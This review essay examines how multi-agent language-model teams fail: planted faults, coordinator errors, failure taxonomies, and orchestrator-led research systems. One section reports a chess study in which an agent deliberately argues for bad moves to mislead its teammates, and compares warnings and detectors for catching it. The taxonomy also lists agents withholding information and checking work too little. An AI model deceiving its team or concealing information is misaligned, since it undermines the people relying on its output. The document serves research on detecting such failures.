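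The success rates of about 3% are weak evidence about ordinary orchestrator-worker teams, in which several workers report back. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the final handover of evidence, the only place where the additional link could help. In some tasks, a run also counted as successful only if the expected evidence had arrived, so failure was almost certain when the only route was blocked. One run with a correct answer failed under this rule.

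One problem with Huang and colleagues' ranking is that the systems differ in size and prompts as well as structure. The faulty agent was one of two agents in one system and one of five in another, and the judge was never the faulty agent in the main comparison. The paper's conclusion also gives losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical systems, which don't match the 5.5% in its results.

The damage also depended on the kind of work. Faulty agents cut programming scores by 22.6% and translation scores by 4.7%. Mistakes in a program's logic did more harm than mistakes in its syntax, which other agents noticed more easily. A few planted errors improved the result. In one run, an obvious bug led another agent to ask for a correction, and the rewrite also fixed an older bug.

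Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, also plant faults to test reliability, using a broader classification that includes errors in communication.

### Mistakes by the coordinator

A mistake in an instruction can affect everyone who follows it, so a faulty coordinator should do more harm than a faulty worker. Huang and colleagues tested this in a small side experiment on 164 programming problems. The two-agent system scored 25.3 when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3 when the agent writing the code was faulty. A simulated software company scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer.

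The difference is in the expected direction both times, but it is only about seven or eight problems, which could easily be chance. Neither faulty instructor was a full orchestrator that divides the work among several agents and combines their results.

Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when the worker never receives its request. In the matched comparisons, no team succeeded after this fault in three of the five sets of tasks: a discussion site, software repairs and office work. The agents had no later chance to get what they needed. On website administration tasks, where agents worked in a loop and could look again, the chain running DeepSeek's model still solved 90.7%. These tests involved a missing instruction. A wrong one might be worse, since the worker would have no obvious reason to ask again.

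A coordinator can also fail because of its design, as the orchestrator in Yang and Shi's customer-service experiment did. None of these studies planted the same errors in an orchestrator with several workers and then in one of the workers to compare the damage. The 5% in the simple model is therefore only an illustration, and the actual figure could be much higher or lower.

### Checks on the work

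Huang and colleagues tested two checks on the systems that suffered most. The "Challenger" gives every agent an instruction to question the results it receives, and the "Inspector" is another agent that reads and corrects every message. In a three-agent programming team, a faulty coder cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. The Challenger raised it to 70.7, the Inspector to 74.4, and the two together to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. When they instead inserted errors directly into the coder's messages, the Challenger worked better than the Inspector (72.0 compared with 67.7).

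These results favour neither central nor peer checking. Peers can challenge each other without a coordinator, while an inspector has to read every message and becomes a bottleneck as the team grows. Neither check noticeably changed the score when there was no planted error. But programs are relatively easy to check, so the same instructions might help less where agents can't run a test.

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, different faults needed different checks. Of the 106 failures in their main test of protections, resending lost messages and removing duplicates fixed 67.9%, and checking the content of the evidence fixed the other 32.1%. Neither approach fixed any failure that the other fixed.

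Incomplete messages were the hardest to notice. Of the failures that followed an incomplete message, 76.2% gave no immediate sign of a problem, whereas losing the final handover always gave one. A summary that omits "six months to June" also looks normal, so the next agent continues working from it.

A check for required items of evidence could repair this if the system then fetched the information again from its source. On the discussion-site tasks, checking and refetching raised the success rate after incomplete messages from 44.4% to 77.8%, the same as without a fault. Sending another copy of corrupted evidence did not help. When the same fault affected every route to the evidence, no check could repair it, and all 18 test runs failed.

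Yu and colleagues looked for the best place to make a single repair. They disabled agents in a team, which lowered its accuracy from 32% to 17%, and then restored one agent's original instructions. When they used their model of error spread to choose that agent, accuracy rose back to about 31%. However, the method requires a fault-free run of the same question for comparison, and a developer who had one usually wouldn't need the repair.

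### Telling peers to look for a bad member

An unreliable member may also argue for its wrong answer, which is harder to deal with than a wrong figure. Computer scientists call the general problem Byzantine fault tolerance. In classical networks, four machines can reach agreement even if one behaves arbitrarily, but the answer they agree on may still be wrong. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that language model agents are more reliable in this setting than traditional software agents and proposes giving more weight to members that seem more credible.

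*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) tested whether it helps to warn the members of a team that one of them could be unreliable. Groups of four agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro played chess against a strong program. On each turn, the agents analysed four possible moves, discussed them and voted. In some games, one agent was a weak player who tried to help, and in others one agent deliberately argued for a poor move.

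The table shows the group's median advantage at the end of 20 games, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An agent playing alone scored 0.

| Group of four | Not warned | Warned that one member may be bad |
|---|---|---|
| No bad member | +198 | +46.5 |
| One weak but honest member | +91 | +64 |
| One misleading member, milder version | −116 | +72 |
| One misleading member, strongest version | −284.5 | +145 |

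The warning helped a great deal when a team had a misleading member but appeared to do harm when it didn't. Honest agents accused each other, singled out the weakest player, or concluded that they must be the misleading member themselves. Warned agents also used 57% more thinking tokens. If we treat these medians as averages, the warning gives a net benefit only if the strongest misleading member is present in more than about a quarter of games.

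The evidence that a warning makes an honest group play worse is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference is highly significant in a test that combines four measures, but one of these is the amount of thinking before the vote, which rose sharply. The share of turns on which the group chose the best move fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 66.9%. Warned groups also scored higher with the strongest misleading member than with no bad member. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that warned groups may have worked better when there was someone real to suspect, but the result may also reflect how much the median of 20 games can vary.

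Huang and colleagues' instruction to challenge results had no such side effect. That instruction directs attention to the work, while a warning about a bad teammate directs it to the other agents. This could explain the difference, but the two studies also used different tasks and models.

Even an agent outside the discussion had difficulty judging the team's members. When Le Mercier and colleagues asked another copy of Gemini to find misleading members, it missed 61% of them, mainly because it trusted any agent that argued sincerely for a plausible move. This result is consistent with a checker sharing the blind spots of the agents it checks.

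A small separate detector model, trained on labelled discussions, worked better. When it only reported its suspicions to the agents, the group with the strongest misleading member scored +30.5. The reports also confused honest groups, where agents who had correctly opposed the majority gave in 85% of the time after reading that no teammate looked suspicious, compared with 31% without the report. When the detector instead removed a suspected agent without telling the others, the group scored +262, about the same as a group with no misleading member. It removed the misleading agent in about nine games out of ten and wrongly removed only one honest agent.

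This detector acts as a central authority over a group whose members otherwise decide as equals, but it does not direct their work. Its advantage over warned peers is partly due to the setup. In the games with removal, the same agent was misleading throughout, so one correct detection was enough for the rest of the game. In the other games, the misleading role moved to a random agent each turn and the agents had no memory of earlier discussions, so warned peers could not keep track of who had misled them.

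## Role-based teams and the ways they fail

Unless researchers planted the error themselves, they have to work out why a team failed from the record of its run. The best-known collection of such records comes largely from role-based teams, in which agents have job titles and work in a fixed order.

### Software companies made of agents

ChatDev and MetaGPT, both from 2023, imitate a software company. ChatDev divides a project into design, coding and testing, and divides each phase into smaller tasks. Two agents handle each task in conversation. One gives instructions and the other carries them out, asking for any missing details. The roles include a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer who reads the code and a tester who runs it.

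MetaGPT works like an assembly line, in which each agent hands a document to the next. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, a project manager lists the tasks, an engineer writes the code and a tester checks it. The prompts contain standard operating procedures for each job, modelled on those of human companies.

The developers of both systems reported that the systems produced better programs than single-agent methods did. But early studies of teams often prepared the same test questions differently and scored answers by different rules, so their results are hard to compare.

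### Tests under the same conditions

*MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) puts more than 20 methods into one program with the same inputs, model settings and scoring. The choice of scoring method alone made a large difference. AgentVerse, which recruits a team of experts for each question, scored 79.0% on a set of mathematics problems when a language model judged the answers, but 25.6% under a rule that compares text. When people checked the judgements, the language model was right more than 98% of the time and the best text rule about 66%.

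The table gives average scores over ten benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, medicine and programming.

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 58.9% | 62.1% |
| Single model told to reason step by step | 61.1% | 62.6% |
| Majority vote | 61.6% | 63.8% |
| Debate | 62.4% | 63.6% |
| AgentVerse | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| MacNet, from ChatDev's developers | 59.8% | 59.5% |
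| AutoGen, a conversation between agents | 53.8% | 57.6% |

Excluding voting, six of the nine team designs in the full comparison beat the plain single model with Llama, but only three did with Qwen. AgentVerse matched step-by-step reasoning with Llama and did slightly worse than it with Qwen. The budgets were unequal, and the better methods generally used more tokens.

ChatDev and MetaGPT are missing from these results. Huang, Ye and colleagues found that MetaGPT's existing structure could not be applied to HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short programming problems. They also judged that its complex system for passing messages had a negligible effect, and replaced it with a simple chain. The ten benchmarks consist of short questions, which give a team of specialists little work to divide, so the results are weak evidence about whole software projects.

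GAIA is a fairer test of teamwork because its questions require web searches, files and programs. With GPT-4.1, a role-playing team called OWL solved 33.9% of the 165 questions. A simpler method with the same tools, based on the single-agent loop of reasoning and tool use, solved 46.1% using about 37% as many tokens as OWL. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, both solved 26.7%. The comparison may be biased toward the simpler method, since Huang, Ye and colleagues built it themselves and limited OWL's retries to save money.

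Some teams fail because of formatting errors before they start on the question. AgentVerse, for example, needs its recruiting agent to list a set number of experts in an exact format. When the system ran on Qwen2.5 14B, a small model, formatting errors accounted for 57% of its failures in mathematics, 53% on general exam questions and about 22% on difficult science questions (the last figure is approximate because the published shares add up to 102%). These figures cover one method on one model, a case the researchers examined because its scores were unusually low. Current models should make far fewer such errors, but the results show that a team's poor score can reflect its software more than its division of labour.

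More recent work has also found little benefit from roles. In one comparison described earlier, a three-role team with two to three times the computing budget only matched a single agent. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates with open-weight models, using the same questions to compare designs that differed in one respect. Giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often they failed. Adding a hierarchy made groups switch answers less often but left the overall failure rate about the same. Teams of seven did not do significantly better than teams of three. Access to a search tool helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that need several facts.

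### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) labelled the failures in 1,642 run records from seven systems, using their Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Nearly half of the records (760) come from ChatDev and MetaGPT, and another 597 come from teams that solve mathematics and exam questions in the AG2 framework. Only 285 come from the other four systems, each of which has a supervisor or planner that directs other agents.

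To build the classification, six experts read about 150 records from five of the systems. The records averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts began without fixed categories, noted what went wrong, and grouped similar problems until they found nothing new. Three annotators then labelled 15 of the records in rounds of five, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions after each round.

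Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Correcting for chance matters here because most records lack most kinds of failure, so two annotators who usually answer "no" will often agree. The 0.88 shows that people who have refined the definitions together apply them in much the same way. On records from two systems that were not used in writing the definitions, the figure was 0.79.

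OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection, so the table mostly reflects a model's judgement. On records that the experts had labelled, its agreement with them had a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures they had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched the experts' labels.

| Group | Kind of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
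| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Acting outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
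| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Checking the result (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found rather than the proportion of runs with each failure. Of 100 ChatDev runs with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, for example, 96 contained repeated steps. The shares also depend on which systems the researchers ran most often. Some later work, including *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), quotes group shares of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, which come from an earlier version of the study.

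In one example of a design failure, a user asked ChatDev for a version of the word game Wordle that chose a new word each day and had no fixed word bank, but the team of agents wrote a program with a fixed list. Cemri and colleagues attribute the failure to how the system interprets requirements, although a weak model could make the same mistake.

In one example of misalignment, a supervisor directed agents that each operated one app. The phone app's agent had access to the required username format but did not pass it on. The supervisor did not ask for it and kept trying to log in with the wrong username until the task failed.

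One checking failure involved a chess program that MetaGPT wrote. The tests confirmed that a knight, a bishop and other pieces could make certain legal moves, but did not check that illegal moves were rejected, so a program that let every piece move anywhere could have passed. ChatDev's reviewers similarly missed that another chess program, though it ran, did not follow the rules.

### Better prompts and better structure

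Cemri and colleagues used the classification to repair two systems. In the AG2 mathematics team, they rewrote the prompt and added a section on verifying the answer. Separately, they replaced the team's two agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier. In ChatDev, they changed the prompts so that only senior agents could end a discussion and the tester had to look for unusual cases. They then changed the order of work so that the program went back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied every review.

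| System and tasks | Original | Better prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

The mathematics results are more reliable because they cover 200 problems and six repetitions. Splitting the work among three specialists did no better than a clearer prompt, and with GPT-4 it did not significantly improve on the original team.

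The new structure for ChatDev produced the paper's largest improvement, 15.6 percentage points. It succeeded on 13 of 32 tasks instead of eight, a difference that could be due to chance. It also solved three more of HumanEval's 164 problems. Repeated review takes more computation, and a single agent given the same amount might have improved too. Cemri and colleagues describe the improvements as insufficient and call for more thorough redesigns.

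### Common failures and decisive failures

A frequent failure may do little harm, so researchers can compare how often each failure appears in successful and failed runs to find out which ones matter. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to agents that diagnose faults in cloud software services. These agents worked alone, so the comparison concerns the failures of individual agents rather than teamwork.

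With Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 59% of successful runs and 71% of failed ones. Incorrect checking appeared in 14% of successful runs and 66% of failed ones. The gap in incorrect checking was also wide with Kimi K2 (43% and 83%) and GPT-OSS-120B (50% and 94%). Repeated steps are the most common failure in the MAST table, but by this measure they are a fairly weak sign that a run has failed, and incorrect checking is a much stronger one.

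However, part of the gap in incorrect checking follows from the definition. An agent that checks a wrong answer and then submits it must have checked incorrectly, even if it could not have found the right answer. Jha and colleagues also give overall shares for the 14 kinds of failure, but these match the published MAST shares almost exactly, so they are not independent confirmation.

Cemri and colleagues made the same comparison for ChatDev and MetaGPT, without telling the labelling model which runs had succeeded. Incorrect checking was only slightly more common in failed runs (25% versus 20% for ChatDev, and 28% versus 17% for MetaGPT). They conclude that two other failures, withholding information and not recognising when to stop, are more likely to be fatal because they appeared only in failed runs. But the percentages imply about 30 runs of each system, with withheld information in one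 failed run per system and failure to stop in two, which is too few to show that either is fatal.

### Debates that do not recover

Pitre and colleagues classified communication failures in a much larger sample of 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. A language model summarised each debate, suggested labels and sorted them into six broad groups, and people revised some of the categories. Three people then examined each of 200 failed debates. The automatic labels matched their agreed labels fairly well, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed and wrongly added labels) of 0.91 for the broad groups and 0.84 for the detailed ones.

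They also labelled 500 successful debates, again hiding the outcome from the model. Of these, 91% contained at least one error.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reaching a group decision | 51% | 93% |
| Recovering from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
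| Keeping a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

The last two rows are specific failures within the broader groups. Reasoning errors were equally common in both sets of debates, which suggests that the sets differed mainly in what happened after a mistake. Many failures appeared in the second round, when the agents first read each other's answers. Premature agreement also made agents nearly three times as likely as usual to ignore a tool's result later, although this happened in only 12% of cases.

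As with incorrect checking, the row on recovery is partly true by definition, because a group that ends on a wrong answer cannot have recovered. Early agreement is more informative because it can happen whether the answer is right or wrong. It is also consistent with the earlier finding that debating agents often abandon correct answers.

A fixed sequence of agents can fail similarly. In one of Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's forecasting cases, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found real evidence. In another, peer criticism led a group to drop a correct minority view. These are single cases, but they show that both chains and peer groups can turn weak evidence into a confident answer.

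### Errors that teams survive

Most classifications start from failed runs, so they miss errors that agents repaired. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) looked for "implicit failures", local errors that do not decide the outcome by themselves. These errors may be visible, such as a web page that fails to load, unlike silent failures, which give no obvious sign that anything is wrong.

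Of the 1,828 records examined, 1,048 came from the MAST collection. Implicit failures appeared in 54% of successful runs and 75% of failed runs. Failed tool calls and unsuitable actions made up almost half of the implicit failures.

The study also recorded who dealt with each error.

| What happened to the error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent corrected it | 619 | 20.3% |
| The same agent found another way | 435 | 14.3% |
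| An orchestrator or planner stepped in | 298 | 9.8% |
| Another agent repaired it | 42 | 1.4% |
| It remained and affected later work | 536 | 17.6% |
| It was trivial or had no clear resolution | 1,114 | 36.6% |

Agents repaired or worked around their own errors about three times as often as anyone else did it for them. This suggests that much of a team's resilience comes from abilities that a single agent also has. Orchestrators stepped in seven times as often as peers, but this doesn't show that they are better at catching errors. Many of the errors come from systems with a manager whose job includes redirecting the others, and the collection contains few peers who could have intervened instead.

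Huang, Narechania and Sinha then tested whether the errors mattered. They restored a run to the point just before an error, replaced the faulty step with a correction and let the team continue. For comparison, they restarted the same run with the error left in. This is the reverse of planting an error, and it gives better evidence of cause than comparing successful and failed runs.

On general exam questions, correcting the error turned 47% of MetaGPT's failed runs into successes, compared with 1% when the error stayed in. Corrections also clearly helped ChatDev and the AG2 team on the same questions, and the AG2 team on olympiad mathematics. They had no clear benefit in the other three combinations of system and task, including both web-search combinations.

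Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, while some of the teams ran on the much smaller Qwen3.6 27B. On a multiple-choice question, correcting one agent's reasoning can amount to supplying the answer. Some of the rescues may therefore reflect the stronger model's help rather than the harm done by the original error.

### Finding the agent and step responsible

Failure attribution is the search for the agent and the step that caused a team to fail. A developer who could do this automatically would know whether to change the orchestrator's instructions, a worker's tools or the final check. Existing methods usually look for one decisive step. *DCFA* (2026), for example, does this using ideas from causal inference. But Pitre and colleagues note that the responsible agent and step can be hard to identify even with the full record.

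Part of the difficulty is that a failure may not have one decisive step. Suppose one worker records half-year revenue for Company 7, and the writer separately puts the wrong company's debt in the final table. Either mistake makes the report wrong, so correcting only one still leaves a failure. For this reason, Pitre and colleagues allow several labels for each debate.

Chance also makes it hard to identify which step caused a failure. When Huang, Narechania and Sinha restarted failed runs of the AG2 team on school mathematics without correcting anything, 42% succeeded. One successful run after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the corrected step caused the failure.

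Language models also disagree about what counts as an error. The MASIF researchers had three other models label 90 of the records that Gemini had labelled. At least two of the three confirmed 69% of the errors that Gemini had found. When two human reviewers saw Gemini's labels, both kept 64 of 73. But in 45 records they found 21 errors that Gemini had missed, and many of these depended on evidence from much earlier in the run. Such omissions are most likely in long records, where developers most need automatic help.

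Some researchers classify what went wrong in the handoff between agents instead of trying to identify the agent at fault. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a method that distinguishes gaps in the data, references that change meaning, corrupted messages and tasks that exceed the recipient's abilities. A revenue figure sent without the words "six months to June" would count as a gap in the data. A developer can then see what to repair in the message, even if it is unclear whether the sender should have included the period or the recipient should have asked for it.

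### Whether the arrangement is to blame

Cemri and colleagues argue that many of the failures they found arise from how the team is organised, and that better models alone will not remove them. Their records give only limited support for this because they all come from teams. The systems failed on between 41% and 87% of tasks, but these rates cannot be attributed to teamwork without knowing how often one agent with the same model would have failed on the same tasks.

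Most of the failure labels do not require a team either. Only two, withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input, involve a second agent by definition, and together they make up less than 3% of the total. Other failures can still come from poor coordination, as when an agent repeats a step because another agent did not report finishing it. But Jha and colleagues found that repeated steps were also the most common failure among single agents.

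The choice of model made a large difference. Across 200 runs with CodeLlama 7B, ChatDev and MetaGPT averaged about seven labeled kinds of failure per run, compared with 2.5 when they used Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. The main closed models in the collection, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind current ones, so the share of each kind of failure may have changed considerably. Newer models could make fewer reasoning errors and still agree too early, but the MAST records are not enough to determine this.

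The best evidence that design matters comes from comparing ChatDev and MetaGPT, the two simulated software companies, with the same model and tasks. With Qwen2.5-Coder, ChatDev failed to recognise when to stop in 94 of 100 runs, and MetaGPT failed to in three. MetaGPT stopped too early in 47 runs, compared with one for ChatDev. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had at least 60% fewer failures of design and communication than ChatDev, but about 1.6 times as many failures of checking. Changing the order of work and the rules for ending it can therefore replace one kind of failure with another.

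MetaGPT's logs also include agents called "SimpleCoder", "SimpleTester" and "SimpleReviewer", which suggests that the researchers ran a smaller team than the full simulated company. The comparison therefore may not show how well the original chain of documents works. Neither system uses an orchestrator to divide a task among parallel workers or lets equal agents divide the work themselves, so the differences between them are little evidence of which of those arrangements is better.

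The kinds of failure may also change when agents do not share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private. It adds failures that MAST does not include, such as never discovering that another agent can do a job. It also argues that repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations do not arise when each agent has its own context. That seems too strong for repeated steps, since single agents often repeat steps too. Finding the right agent is barely a problem in a team of five with fixed job titles, but it could become serious with thousands to choose from.

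## Research systems led by an orchestrator

ChatDev and MetaGPT follow an order of work that their developers fixed in advance. Research is harder to plan this way, because a researcher often can't know which sources to open until the first searches return results. An orchestrator can revise the plan during the run. Microsoft's Magentic-One (2024) was an early system of this kind. Its orchestrator kept a written record of the plan and progress, assigned steps to agents that handled web pages, files or code, and made a new plan when the work stalled.

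The best-known example is the research feature of Anthropic's Claude, which the company described in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). The performance figures are Anthropic's own, and the most quoted one comes from an internal test.

### From a question to a cited report

Suppose a user asks which companies were building AI agents in 2025. The lead agent first decides how to approach the question, which tools to use and how many workers it needs. It then saves this plan outside its context window, because the software cuts off text once the context exceeds 200,000 tokens, and the plan could be lost.

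Next, the lead starts the workers and writes each a brief, which should state the objective, the format of the answer, which tools and sources to use, and where the task ends. Each worker searches the web, evaluates the results, identifies what is still missing, and writes its next query accordingly. It then sends back a condensed report, in this case a list of companies.

The lead combines the reports and decides whether they answer the question. If they don't, it can start more workers or change its strategy. Otherwise it passes the findings to a citation agent, which finds the passages in the documents that support each claim in the report.

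In the report on ten companies, the citation agent would have the page headed "six months to June" in its context. But Anthropic describes its task as finding where citations belong, which is different from checking whether the claims are right. It could cite the half-year filing for a full-year revenue figure, making the mistake look well sourced.

Condensed reports also lose detail. For long results such as code or tables, Anthropic suggests that workers save their output to a file and send the lead only a reference to it. This preserves the full result and saves the tokens the lead would use to copy it. However, the lead can detect a problem in the file only if it opens it.

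### Early failures and fixes

Early versions of Anthropic's system started as many as 50 workers for a simple question. Agents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist and distracted each other with constant updates, and some kept searching when they already had enough information. Models are poor at judging how much effort a question needs, so Anthropic wrote rules into the lead agent's instructions. A simple fact gets one agent and three to ten tool calls, a direct comparison gets two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can get more than ten workers.

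The first briefs were too short. When the lead told workers only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Longer briefs with clear boundaries reduced this overlap.

The agents also tended to start their searches with long, specific queries that returned few results, so Anthropic now instructs them to start broadly and then narrow down. Automated tests missed the agents' preference for pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers and other authoritative sources, but human testers noticed it. Anthropic had an agent try out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

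Only some of these fixes improve coordination between agents. A single agent would also benefit from broader queries, better sources and clearer tool descriptions, so a fair comparison has to give it the same improvements. According to Anthropic, one prompt change early in development might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, a relative gain of 167%. That is larger than the gain the company reports for the whole team over a single agent.

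The lead's prompt needed particular care because small changes to it altered the workers' behaviour unpredictably, a practical example of the problem with faulty coordinators.

### Waiting for the slowest worker

In the 2025 system, the lead waits for every worker in a batch before it takes its next step. If four workers need 3, 4, 5 and 20 minutes, the lead waits 20 minutes, although three reports are ready after five. One of those reports might show that the fourth worker is on the wrong track, but the lead can't redirect it, and the other workers can't warn it.

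Anthropic accepted this delay because it simplifies coordination. A lead that acts on each report as it arrives has to track what is missing, keep the results consistent, and deal with errors that other agents may already have built on. Anthropic says that by April 2026 its programming agent, Claude Code, could run workers in the background while the main agent continued. In coding experiments by Samway and colleagues, leads that kept working often acted on partial results and scored lower.

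Even with the waiting, parallel work cut research time on complex questions by up to 90% compared with Anthropic's earlier agents, which searched one step at a time. That figure combines the effects of starting three to five workers at once and having each worker use three or more tools at once. If four workers and three simultaneous tool calls each divided the work perfectly, they would cut the time by 92%. On the same assumption, a single agent making three simultaneous calls would cut it by 67%.

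Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, warns that teams of agents often take longer overall than a single agent because they do much more work. It gives thoroughness, rather than speed, as the main benefit of parallel agents.

### What the 90.2% figure compares

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Sonnet 4 is the smaller model, so the gain did not come from stronger workers.

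Anthropic does not report either system's score or the number of questions. If 90.2% is a relative gain and the highest possible score is 100%, the single agent scored at most 52.6% (100 / 1.902). An increase from 20% to 38% would fit the figure, as would one from 50% to 95%. The company gives one example, a search for the board members of S&P 500 technology companies. The team of agents divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

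The team probably used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The ratio between them is

15 ÷ 4 = 3.75.

A team therefore uses nearly four times the tokens of one agent, a coordination overhead of 275%. These figures are typical values from the company's data and may not match the internal test. Part of the difference may also arise because people give harder questions to the multi-agent system. But the later guidance gives a similar range of 3 to 10 times the tokens of a single agent for equivalent tasks.

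Anthropic's comparison changes both the arrangement of the agents and the amount of computation, so it can't show how much each contributes to the gain. Anthropic could have separated the two by giving the single agent 3.75 times its usual tokens, or by running it several times and combining the answers, but it reports no such test. Kim and colleagues tried to match the amount of computation and found almost no difference between a single agent and an orchestrator-worker team in web browsing.

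Anthropic attributes the success of teams mainly to the number of tokens they use. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

Token use "explained" the scores in the statistical sense. It predicts a system's score fairly well, but this doesn't prove that the tokens caused the success. An agent may use more tokens because it has found a promising lead to follow. The arrangement of the agents is not one of the three factors. If the analysis covered both single agents and teams, at most 5% of the variance is left for everything else, including the arrangement. The arrangement could still matter, since a team may do better because it can use more tokens.

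Anthropic reported that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 produced a larger performance gain than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

None of these figures compares an orchestrator with peers. Five peer agents that shared their findings in a common file would also have had five context windows and a larger token budget, and might have gained as much.

### Whether one agent could have used the tokens

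Defenders of the team design can reply that a single agent could not have made good use of four times the tokens. Suppose five workers each read 150,000 tokens of web pages and return a 2,000-token report. The team has read 750,000 tokens, but only 10,000 enter the lead's context. A single agent with a 200,000-token window would have to summarise or discard its earlier reading several times to read the same pages, and its recall would get worse well before the window was full.

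Anthropic calls this benefit context isolation, and its example is a customer service agent that has to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens irrelevant to the fault. A separate agent can read the history and return the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. Isolation also means that if one worker follows a false lead, the others don't read its reasoning and are less likely to make the same mistake.

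Dividing searches among workers can also reduce repeated processing, because a model processes its whole context again at each turn. If every search adds 2,000 tokens, a single agent that makes 50 searches processes about 2.55 million tokens in total, although its context never exceeds 100,000. If five workers make ten searches each, they process 550,000 tokens between them. The cost saving is smaller, since developers usually pay much less for text the model has recently processed. Teams of agents still tend to use more tokens overall than a single agent.

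Willison, an independent software developer, also thinks the main value of subagents (another name for workers) is that they protect the main agent's context. Cognition, which makes a programming agent, sees this separation of context as a weakness. According to LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, Cognition argues that dividing work makes it harder to give each agent the context it needs. Cognition illustrates this with a few simple examples rather than an experiment.

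The two views are compatible, because whether to isolate a worker depends on whether someone can tell in advance what the worker needs to know and what the lead needs to hear back. Anthropic recommends isolation when a subtask brings in more than 1,000 tokens, most of them are irrelevant to the main task, and it is clear what to extract. The last condition is easy to misjudge. For example, a worker asked only for a revenue figure may leave out that it covers the "six months to June".

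The case for isolation also weakens as models improve. The current flagship Claude models have context windows five times as large as the one in the 2025 research system, and agents that summarise their own history can work for much longer.

### A coordinator against a model that reads everything

In *SPD-RAG*, Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026) tested a coordinator on tasks much like the report on ten companies. Questions came with an average of 11 financial reports or academic papers, 200,000 to 250,000 tokens in total, and every document was relevant to the answer. The coordinator listed what to extract, a separate worker searched each document, and another step then merged the findings. The coordinator and the merging step used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the workers used the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 scored the answers to 102 questions from 0 to 100.

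| System | What it could read | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no search | All documents in full | 68.0 |
| Coordinator, one worker per document | Up to 5 searches in each document | 58.1 |
| One model after a fixed search | The best matches from all documents | 33.0 |
| Single agent that searches repeatedly | Up to 10 rounds of search across all documents | 32.8 |

The limits on searching were very unequal, which makes the coordinator's 25-point lead over the single searching agent weaker evidence for teams. With 11 documents, the workers could make 55 searches between them, while the single agent could make about 10 at one search per round. Each search returned at most five passages of about 1,000 tokens, so the single agent could read about 50,000 tokens. That was at most a quarter of the material, so it was bound to miss things in a test where every document matters. On questions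 that needed only a single fact, all the searching systems scored between 69 and 74.

Comparing the coordinator with the model that read everything is a better test of context isolation. The coordinator scored about ten points lower but cost only 38% as much, so isolation saved money but reduced accuracy for collections that fit in one context window. This result may not hold for collections too large for any window, where the reading has to be divided.

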